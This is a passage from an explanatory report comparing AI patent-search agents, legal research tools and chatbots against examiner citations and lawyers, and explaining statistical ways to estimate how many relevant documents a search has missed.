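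These percentages measure recall against one examiner's citations, which can make the agents look worse than they are. An examiner who has enough to reject a claim can stop looking. If ten old patents disclose the same lid and the examiner cited one of them, an agent that finds a different one gets no credit.

The collection has the opposite effect, because the researchers made sure it contained every cited reference and it is much smaller than the real one. Blume and colleagues' estimates, by comparison, imply about 70 million inventions with a patent document in English. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

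The results also apply only to the models and software tested. Stronger models have since succeeded Claude Opus 5, and the test included no agent built on an OpenAI or Google model. All the agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which may matter a great deal. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test by the patent-search vendor PatSnap, reports that Claude Opus 5 found 55% of the references in validity searches with one agent program and 8% with another.

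### Comparison with a single vector search

An agent that takes up to 50 steps costs far more to run than one vector search, so it should find more. Wang and colleagues compared the two by ranking the patents from each agent's search and cutting the list to the same length as an ordinary ranking. The table shows the share of examiner-cited patents in the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 results.

| Method | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 | First 100 |
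|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.8% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Vector search, BGE-M3 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 31.9% |
| Vector search, PatEmbed-Large | 22.7% | 28.6% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 5 | 19.3% | 28.0% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| Agent, Qwen3.7-Max | 17.6% | 25.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

In the first 100 patents returned, the best agent found 45.71% of the references, and plain vector search with PatEmbed-Large, a model trained on patents, found 45.98%. The vector search was also slightly ahead in the three shorter result lists. PatEmbed-Large had some advantage because its training included citation search, the task this test scores.

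But Claude Opus 5 used BGE-M3 as its vector tool instead of PatEmbed-Large. BGE-M3 is a general embedding model that found only 31.87% of the references by itself. The agent found over 40% more references than that by rewording its queries and combining tools. This fits the finding by Wikum and colleagues that a better query vector usually exists, even when the model's first one fails. This evidence suggests that a firm with a weak embedding model could get about the same candidates by adding a strong agent or by switching to an embedding model trained on patents. Switching models is probably much cheaper to run.

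Unlike vector search, an agent also reads the candidates. Someone who reads all 100 patents from the vector search, and judges them correctly, finds 46% of the cited patents. A user who relies on the references in Claude Opus 5's office action gets 32% of the cited patents and papers, but has far less to read. The reduced reading may be worth the missed documents in an inventor's first look at a field, but it isn't in a clearance search.

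The last two columns also suggest that some agents ran out of new patents to list. Between the 50th patent and the 100th, the PatEmbed-Large search gained 7.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 5 gained 8.3, while Qwen3.7-Max gained only 1.7 and Qwen3.5-9B only 1.2. A ranking of the whole collection always contains another 50 patents, but an agent's list stops growing when the agent stops searching or when its new queries keep returning patents it has already seen.

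When the researchers gave the small Qwen3.5-4B agent the better embedding model, the share of references in its results rose from 23.2% to 24.6%, but the share that it used fell from 12.0% to 11.6%. They suspect that the better embedding model returned more documents that looked alike, which made it harder for the agent to choose among them. The drop is too small to mean much, and a stronger agent might make better use of the extra documents.

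### Single tools and training

The researchers also restricted agents to one search tool at a time. PatEx-Agent's results contained 38.7% of the examiners' references with all three tools, 37.2% with only vector search, and 25.1% with only Boolean search. For this agent, adding Boolean search and BM25 to vector search raised the share found by just 1.5 percentage points. The two extra tools also raised the share of references that the agent used.

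PatEx-Agent is a trained version of Qwen3.5-4B. With Boolean search alone, the untrained model reached only 10.1%, so training made its Boolean searching about two and a half times as productive. The improvement matters to firms that can't send a client's unpublished invention to an outside service, because they can run a model of this size on their own computers.

To create the training examples, the researchers had a larger model, GLM-5.3, run 10,000 searches and kept about 3,000 of the best. They graded the searches without using examiner citations. A search scored well if the agent opened documents near the top of its results, if each new query built on what it had just read, if the opened documents supported the references in its report, and if the report addressed every claim.

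Training on the selected searches raised the share of references used from 12.0% to 18.2%. When the model was trained instead on 3,000 searches picked at random from the same pool, the share stayed at 12.0% and recall in the first ten patents fell from 14.9% to 11.6%.

None of the four grades measures whether GLM-5.3 missed a good query. An agent can move sensibly from one query to the next, cite only documents it has read, and still miss the most important patent. GLM-5.3's results contained 40.4% of the examiners' references, compared with 38.7% for PatEx-Agent, which was trained on its searches. Training PatEx-Agent on more of the same searches is therefore unlikely to improve it much.

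### Right decisions from incomplete searches

Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the examiner's decision in 87.6% of cases, more often than any other agent, but it used only 19.5% of the examiner's references. Claude Opus 5 used 32.4% and agreed slightly less often.

One reason is that an examiner can reject a claim without citing every relevant reference, so the agent may have found a good one that the examiner didn't cite. Examiners can also reject a claim for reasons unrelated to prior art, such as unclear wording.

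A less flattering explanation is that US examiners reject most applications on first review. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?* cites a Yale study of applications filed from 1996 to 2005, in which examiners rejected 86.4% on first review and allowed 11.4%. Applicants abandoned the rest before any decision. Excluding those, the first-review rejection rate was about 88%.

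More recent figures show the same pattern even for applications on a fast track at the US patent office (USPTO), which is open to applications whose claims another country's office has already found allowable. USPTO's *CY 2024 PPH Statistics Data* shows that examiners allowed only 32.9% of applications at the first action in the main group, which covers the ten offices that account for most of the requests.

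PatEx-Bench also uses the first decision on each application. If its 1,000 applications resemble US applications in general, a program that rejected all of them without searching would agree with the examiner about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the best agent. The agents did much worse at naming the legal grounds for the decision, where rejecting every application helps little. Claude Opus 5 scored 57 out of 100 on this task, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 52.

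*PatRe*, an earlier benchmark from the same team, includes the later rounds of examination, in which applicants argue back and amend their claims. Outcomes are harder to guess in these rounds. Carley and Hegde, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications and found that 55.8% eventually became patents without follow-on applications. The best models in *PatRe* matched the examiner's decision only about half the time.

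Prior art also made little difference to the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5-mini. It was right 51.4% of the time with no prior art and 50.0% of the time when the researchers gave it the references from the real examination. The models tested were smaller and older than the ones in PatEx-Bench, but the result shows that a decision score may depend very little on the search behind it.

The same thing can happen in a clearance search, where the usual answer is the opposite one. Suppose a company checks 100 planned products, ten of which are each blocked by one patent. A tool with 30% recall and no false alarms finds three of the ten patents and clears the other 97 products. It is right about 93 of the 100 products, but it has cleared seven of the ten it should have stopped. A tool that cleared everything without searching would have been right about 90.

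Anyone who judges a search tool by its conclusions should therefore first work out how often giving the same answer every time would have been right, and then check the tool's record on the less common outcome, here the ten blocked products. A correct "not new" is also easier to trust than a correct "new", because a reader can open the cited document and look for the lid.

The PatEx-Bench software logs every query, result and opened document, so someone who knows of a relevant patent can find the step where the agent missed it. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* still describes agents as hard to audit document by document. A log can show that an agent didn't open a patent, but unlike a Boolean query, it contains no rule that explains why.

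### Public chatbots

Inventors without access to a professional database may describe their idea to a chatbot instead. Whitlock and Wetzel (2026), in *Hallucinations and Hits*, tried this with the publicly available versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to see whether a novice could use them for a preliminary search. Their article appeared in the journal of an association of US libraries that help the public with patents.

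They tested how accurate and consistent the five chatbots' answers were, how much their results overlapped, and whether they could suggest relevant prior art from neighbouring fields. They also tested practical features, such as reading an image or a link, finding material other than patents, and helping with the codes patent offices use to classify inventions. They see a potential benefit for the public but conclude that even a preliminary search needs consistent, reliable output and a person to verify it.

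A search confined to a patent database mostly avoids the "hallucinations" mentioned in the title. A chatbot writing from memory can give a patent number that belongs to a different invention or to none. The user can catch this by looking up each number in a free database such as Google Patents.

Looking up the patent numbers doesn't reveal what the chatbot left out. A second chatbot may find other patents, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that the search is complete, since both may have missed the same ones. The answers can also change when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, so a test of one version is a poor guide to how the next will perform.

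## Legal research tools that write an answer

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell tools that answer a lawyer's question in a few paragraphs and cite court decisions in support. A traditional search gives the lawyer a list of decisions to read, many of them irrelevant. A written answer cites only a handful, so it matters much more that they are the right ones.

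### From question to answer

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for passages relevant to the question and gives the best ones to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of such tools, compares this to an open-book exam. Without the search, the model would have to rely on what it retained from training, which may be very little if the case is obscure.

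Suppose a mousetrap broke a customer's finger 26 months ago, and the customer's lawyer asks a tool how long the client has to sue. State law allows two years. In *Adams v. Cole*, an invented case, an appeal court dismissed a claim filed 26 months after an accident. Later, in *Reyes v. Hart*, also invented, the state's supreme court held that if a maker hides a defect, the two years start only when the customer could have discovered it. The mousetrap's maker hid the defect, so the lawyer needs *Reyes*.

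An incomplete query can cause the tool to miss *Reyes*. If the lawyer doesn't mention the hidden defect, nothing in the query points to the case, and if the lawyer doesn't name the state, the tool may search the wrong law. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model from Thomson Reuters, includes a test of whether models detect missing information. In one question, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the model should detect that the question doesn't specify which state's law applies or who owns the goat.

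The search can also rank *Reyes* too low, because the opinion uses the terms "accrual" and "concealment" while the lawyer asked about time to sue. Magesh and colleagues found real errors of this kind. When they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about the unrelated term "moral turpitude". When they asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, a Thomson Reuters tool found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which the tool would have had to identify before searching.

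Only some of the retrieved passages will fit in the model's prompt. The prompt may include a passage from *Reyes* that summarises the old rule but omit the paragraph that changes it. Even if that paragraph is included, the model may leave it out of the answer. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many statements of a general rule may follow that rule even when the retrieved text contains an exception.

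If *Reyes* drops out at any of these steps, the lawyer might read: "An injured person has two years to sue. In *Adams v. Cole*, the court of appeals dismissed a claim filed 26 months after the accident." Both sentences are accurate. In this example, *Adams* is a real decision that supports the two-year limit, and no court has overruled it. But a lawyer who relied on this answer would probably tell the client it was too late to sue.

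### Invented, misread and missing cases

The best-known failure is citing a case that doesn't exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, and that some courts have punished the lawyers responsible. The count comes from a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. A reader can catch an invented case in a minute by looking up the citation. Retrieval makes the error less common because the model can copy citations from real documents.

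A citation to a real case that doesn't support the statement takes longer to catch, because someone has to read the case. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it described a real decision by a different judge. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the Court had held the opposite. The tools also attributed one side's arguments to the court.

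If the answer leaves out a controlling case, nothing in it points the reader to that case. The lawyer in the mousetrap example can check every sentence and citation without finding a mistake, and the answer would read the same if *Reyes* didn't exist. To find *Reyes*, the lawyer has to search the law again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Lawyers can catch some omissions by reading the cited sources. In the researchers' test, Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law made it a crime to sleep or camp on state land without permission, and cited *Byrd v. State*. It left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that decision. A lawyer who opened *Byrd* would discover this, but only because the answer happened to cite the case that contradicted it.

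### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three commercial tools in the spring of 2024. They put together 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so they couldn't later select only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 concerned points on which courts disagreed or the law had changed, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

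The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. An answer was "incomplete" if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without citations. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

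| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. Ask Practical Law AI does as well as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it answered so few questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

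Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where the model more often had useful documents and misread them. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so each had more chances to contain a mistake.

The study measured correctness, and its "incomplete" category doesn't cover missing cases. The researchers counted an answer as correct even if it answered only part of the question, so the mousetrap answer would have counted as accurate. The share of Lexis+ AI answers that were both correct and complete may therefore have been well below 65%.

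### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's research tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of guides and checklists written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Thomson Reuters objected that this product wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

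Thomson Reuters's objection was fair, and the company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. They ran the same questions on it in late May. It answered far more of them than Ask Practical Law AI had, but it hallucinated about twice as often.

LexisNexis objected that Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination more broadly than it did. It had promised that the linked citations in its answers would lead to real documents, not that every answer would be right. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. Magesh and colleagues kept their definition, pointing out that under the narrower one a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be "hallucination-free". They acknowledged that their results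 didn't apply to the new version.

They also acknowledged choosing hard questions, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers in everyday use. The tools have changed a great deal since then, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution. LLRX also reports that a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

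### Vals AI's comparison with lawyers

*VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, compared practising lawyers with ChatGPT and three AI products made for lawyers, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

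The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78 to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. A Business Wire press release about Alexi's results gives the lawyers' accuracy as 71%. The AI products seem to have beaten the lawyers mainly by being more thorough. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the general rule and left out the exceptions. They scored 18% on that question, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

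The test partly measured completeness. Accuracy made up half of the score, and graders deducted accuracy points for leaving out parts of the model answer. Another 40% depended on citing the right authorities, and the last 10% on clarity. But an answer could lose only a third of the accuracy points for a modest omission, and a third of the citation points for citing a lower court when a higher one had decided the matter. An otherwise perfect answer with both flaws would score 70%, slightly more than the lawyers' average.

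Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial aid. The reference answer listed Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado's law was about to expire. None of the legal products found Colorado. ChatGPT found Maryland and New York, whose laws were still in force, but cited only an article. The lawyers scored 55%.

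Vals AI told the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law", so the questions didn't fully test whether a tool could find the right source by itself. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* adds that most of the questions seemed to have a single direct answer, which makes them easier than open-ended research where a contrary line of cases is likely to matter.

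Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that none of the market leaders appeared in the results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore make legal AI products in general look better than they are, and they do not cover Lexis or Westlaw.

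### A test that requires a complete answer

Vals AI's next test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a much stricter standard. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law and listed everything that a correct answer to each must contain, such as a particular statute, exception or controlling case. The lists average 9.4 items. An answer passes only if it contains every item and all its citations are correct.

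The researchers tested 13 language models released between February and June 2026. Each worked as a search agent with access to the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. For six of them, the table shows the share of questions they passed, the share of available points they earned, and the share of questions they passed without search tools.

| Model | Passed | Points earned | Passed without search |
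|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The best model earned 85% of the points but passed fewer than half the questions. Across all 13 models, about 27 of every 100 answers passed. Another 4 satisfied every item on the list but had a bad citation. About 30 missed a central item, and the remaining 39 missed only lesser ones, though these were often a required statute or controlling case. Checking citations would therefore have caught only a small part of what was wrong with the answers. These figures don't give the rate of missing cases, because the test doesn't separate items that an answer left out from items it got wrong.

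One sample question is about a Virginia haulage company that wants to stop paying for two leased refrigerated trailers because they broke down. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, and checks confirmed all eight, but its answer missed one of the 12 required items. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and included all 12 items but gave no citations.

Models did worst on the questions where a missing case is most likely to mislead a reader. They passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling multiple or conflicting authorities, and 29.9% of the others. More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made about four times as many tool calls per question as Claude Opus 4.8 but passed about a third as many questions. The stronger agents spent more of their effort reading what they found.

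No lawyers took the test, so we don't know how many would pass. Judging by the Federal Trade Commission question, some would fail for being too brief. The results don't apply directly to Westlaw or Lexis, which have their own databases and software. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a company test of 53 research questions that scores completeness separately from whether the sources support each claim. The company reports that its model did better on both than leading models searching the open web. But its model could search Westlaw, so the database may explain much of the difference.

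Drozdov and colleagues and Thomson Reuters both use language models as graders, which works better when the model is given a list of required items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, found that models were poor at noticing what a note had left out. They improved when the software listed the facts from the consultation and asked about each one separately. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether an answer has left anything out, without giving it a list, is therefore using the method that works less well. The list for a medical note can come from a transcript of the consultation, but in legal research someone has to know the relevant law before they can write the list.

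### Surveys of state laws

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured recall directly, but for statutes instead of cases. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile.

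| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% |
| Answering yes to everything | 100% | 50% |

Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws. Westlaw had high recall, but answering yes every time would have given the same precision and higher recall, as the last row of the table shows. For 24 of the questions, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Half of its answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer can also split a large survey into small batches.

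STARA is a research tool that some of the authors helped to develop. It narrows the statutes with a keyword filter, and a language model then reads each remaining provision. This takes far longer than the commercial surveys, whose vendors promise results in minutes. The authors checked the 181 laws that STARA had apparently reported in error and found that 135 were real laws that the government's lawyers had missed. Adding these to the answer key raised STARA's precision to 94% and its recall to 89%. The authors didn't fully recheck the commercial tools' errors, so the figures for those tools remain uncorrected. Many of the laws that STARA missed used unusual wording, so the keyword filter had probably excluded them before the model could read them.

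Tests like this are rare. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that evaluations appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each evaluation measures something different. None of the tests described here measures how often a current commercial tool leaves out a controlling case.

### Citators

A citator is a database that lists the later decisions citing a given case and marks whether they followed, criticised or overruled it. Lexis has Shepard's, and Westlaw has KeyCite. Lawyers relied on citators long before language models, and the AI tools now use them to check their own citations.

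A citator works from a case that the lawyer already has. In the mousetrap example, a lawyer who looked up *Adams* would find no warning, since *Reyes* didn't overrule it. The citator will list *Reyes* among the later decisions only if the *Reyes* opinion cites *Adams*, and a lawyer who reads through the list may then find it.

A positive citator symbol can also be misleading. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it gave "undue burden" as the standard courts use to judge abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022. The answer cited a state decision that described the old standard. The citator, Shepard's, correctly gave that decision a positive symbol because no court had overturned it.

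Westlaw's tool had the opposite problem. It sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. The reader would then get the rule without the flag that could have shown that it was outdated. A red flag can also mislead because it means that a case is bad law on at least one point, but the case may still be good law on the point the lawyer needs.

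Thomson Reuters also tests whether a model refuses or suggests an alternative when a user tells it to draft a document based on an overruled case. The test in *Thomson* uses 401 such cases. It is useful for checking whether a model catches bad law already in the lawyer's instructions, but it doesn't test whether the model can find a case nobody mentioned.

### Searching for contrary authority

The main way to check for a missing case is to search again from the other side's point of view. The lawyer in the mousetrap example could ask for decisions that allowed a claim after more than two years, instead of asking how long the client has. That wording is much closer to *Reyes*. The lawyer could also limit a search to the state supreme court's decisions after *Adams*, or look up the statute in a legal encyclopedia, where an editor may have listed the exceptions. Asking the same tool to check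 its answer is less useful because it may run the same query and find the same passages. Searching for contrary decisions also matters because US lawyers must tell the court about controlling ones that go against their client.

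## Estimating how much one search has missed

A lawyer who searches for contrary authority may find a missed case but still won't know how many others remain. Estimating that number requires examining documents the search left out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the results, however carefully, can't replace this step. A search could return exactly the same documents from two collections, one where everything else is irrelevant and one where everything else is relevant. Someone who reads only the results can't tell the two collections apart, so a guarantee based on the results alone would have to allow for the worse one.

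### The elusion test

In document review, lawyers can look for missed documents in the discard pile. Suppose a review covers 100,000 documents and keeps 12,000, of which 10,200 are relevant. The lawyers draw 1,500 documents at random from the 88,000 discarded ones, read them and find 15 relevant. The elusion rate is 15/1,500, or 1%. If the rest of the pile resembles the sample, it contains about 880 relevant documents, and

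recall = 10,200 / (10,200 + 880) = 92%

Another random sample might easily contain 11 or 20 relevant documents instead of 15. The 95% interval for 15 out of 1,500 is about 0.56% to 1.64%, which corresponds to roughly 490 to 1,440 missed documents and a recall of about 88% to 95%.

This assumes that the lawyers read all 12,000 documents they kept. If they read only a sample, the 10,200 figure is also uncertain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 500 kept sentences contains 100 relevant ones, and a sample of 300 discarded sentences contains none. These samples give an estimated recall of 100%, but they support only the conclusion that recall is at least 85%, with 95% confidence.

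A low elusion rate doesn't imply high recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes inferring high recall from low elusion as a common mistake. Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which makes aiR. In one of its examples, 100,000 of a million documents are responsive, and the review discards 900,000 documents with an elusion rate of 5%. The review therefore misses 45,000 responsive documents, so its recall is only 55%.

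The problem is worse when few documents are responsive. In another of their examples, an initial sample suggests that about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and the review keeps 8,500. The lawyers sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. That interval treats the 10,000 as exact, although it came from a sample. Counting the responsive documents among the 8,500 would be better. If there were 6,710, as the example's figures imply, the same elusion interval would give recall of 53% to 80%.

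A team can also estimate recall directly by sampling the whole collection and checking what share of the responsive documents in the sample the review kept. Lawyers often cite 385 as the sample size for a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that the sample must contain 385 responsive documents, not just 385 documents. If 2% of the collection is responsive, the lawyers have to read about 19,000 documents to find that many.

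### A sample with no relevant documents

When a random sample from the discard pile contains nothing relevant, the estimated elusion rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If a share p of the pile is relevant, the chance that n random documents are all irrelevant is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if all n documents are irrelevant, the elusion rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. At that confidence level, showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 documents with none relevant, and showing 0.5% takes 598.

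In the example with 88,000 discarded documents, a sample of 1,500 with nothing relevant would limit the number missed to about 176. Since the review found 10,200 relevant documents, recall would be at least 98%. If the sample were only 300, again with nothing relevant, the limit would rise to 880 missed documents and recall could be as low as 92%. If the review had found only 500 relevant documents, the same sample of 300 would leave open the possibility that recall was as low as 36%. A report that a sample of the discard pile contained nothing relevant therefore means little unless it also gives the size of the sample, the size of the pile and the number of relevant documents found.

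### Why random sampling fails for patents

Suppose a search of 10 million patents has missed all five relevant ones. A random sample of 1,500 has about a 1-in-1,300 chance of containing any of them. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20,000 missed patents. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the sample has to cover 45% of the collection, or 4.5 million patents.

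Choosing the documents more cleverly doesn't solve this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method that reliably rules out m missed documents among N must read on the order of N/m documents, even if it uses each answer to decide what to read next. Here, a method with a 5% risk of a false all-clear would have to read about 900,000 patents on average, even if it gave the all-clear only half the time when nothing was missing.

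The proof applies to methods that must work wherever the relevant documents are. A searcher usually has some idea where to look, as Blair and Maron did when they sampled documents that had narrowly failed to match a query. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also use this kind of knowledge, dividing the discarded documents into groups and sampling more heavily from those likely to contain relevant ones. In a patent collection, though, the unlikely group is so large that the uncertainty about it far outweighs the uncertainty about the rest. Sampling the near misses can therefore reveal that a patent search was poor, but not establish that it was complete.

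### Testing a search with known documents

A patent searcher can test a search by checking whether it finds documents already known to be relevant, perhaps from an old lawsuit or a foreign office's search report. The person writing the queries must not have seen these documents. *Existing evidence on the effects of photovoltaic panels on biodiversity*, an ecology review, used a test list of 26 articles that the team gathered with help from experts and earlier reports. Two large databases each contained 25 of them, and a third contained 18. One article was in none of the three, so no query could have found it there.

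If a search finds all 26 documents on such a list, the logic behind the rule of three puts its recall at 89% or more. But that assumes the 26 are a random sample of everything relevant, and they almost never are. Someone has already found them, probably with similar words in similar databases, so they are likely to be easier to find than the rest. A search that finds all 26 may therefore still have missed more obscure documents, though missing several of the 26 would be a sign of a serious problem.

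Altering the known documents makes the test harder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest choosing in advance how to alter them, such as by rewording, spelling variants or scanning errors, and measuring how often the search misses the altered copies. For the mousetrap, a language model could rewrite known patents so that "spring" becomes "resilient member". The result applies only to the kinds of alteration tested, so it doesn't show whether the search would find a patent that uses the term "lure receptacle".

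Citation chasing starts from the relevant documents a search has found and checks the documents they cite and the documents that cite them. It is useful because one document can cite another without sharing its wording. *Database combinations to retrieve systematic reviews in overviews of reviews* (2020) reports that two databases plus a check of reference lists covered more than 99% of 1,219 medical reviews. That figure measures whether the reviews were available in those sources, and an actual search would usually find fewer. Citation chasing may be harder still for patents. A door-hinge maker's patent on a spring may have no citation link to any mousetrap patent, and a recent patent has had little time to be cited.

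Citation chasing can also serve as a second search for estimating the recall of the original one. If it leads to 12 relevant patents, nine of which the original search had already found, the original search's recall was perhaps 75%.

### Comparing two searches

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant patents, another finds 15, and ten patents appear in both sets. The second search found ten of the first one's 20, which suggests that its recall is 50%. If its 15 patents are half of all the relevant ones, there are 30. In general,

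estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two searches found 25 different patents between them, so about five are still missing. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate wildlife populations. They catch animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. According to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, epidemiologists also use it to estimate how complete disease registers are.

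With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If eight patents had appeared in both sets instead of ten, the estimated total would be between 37 and 38. With 12 in both, it would be 25.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a patent missed by one search is no more likely than any other patent to be missed by the second. Suppose there are 40 relevant patents, and ten use such odd wording that neither tool can find them. The tools would still find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with ten in common, and the formula would still give a total of 30. The estimated number of missed patents would be five, but the actual number would be 15.

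If the same patents are easy for both tools to find and the same ones are hard, the results overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Two vector searches trained on examiner citations are therefore a poor pair, because they probably miss many of the same patents. A keyword search and a search that follows citations are a better pair. But two searches that cover different collections, such as Japanese patents and American patents, will overlap little and make the estimate too high.

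With three or more searches, a statistical model can allow for some of the dependence between them, but the estimate then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison of two ways to choose the model when estimating how many articles two medical reviews had missed. The estimates were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. The 95% intervals for the second review, 116 to 168 and 159 to 223, overlapped only slightly. An interval from one model therefore understates the uncertainty.

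Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, apply this idea inside a single review by having several learning models suggest documents. Chao's estimator compares how many relevant documents turned up only once with how many turned up twice. In its simplest form, the estimated number still missing is

(found once)² / (2 × found twice)

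If 12 documents turned up once and 18 turned up twice, the estimate is 144/36, or four missed documents. The formula gives a minimum when some documents are harder to find than others, so it handles unequal difficulty better than the two-search formula. Bron and colleagues report that, in simulations on several datasets, it worked well as a signal to stop searching. Still, a document that every model ranks near the bottom won't turn up at all, so it adds to neither count.

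### Stopping when the results dry up

Near the end of a review with continuous active learning, lawyers read long runs of irrelevant documents. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of these in a row, such as 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues write that this rule often leads to low recall or saves little work.

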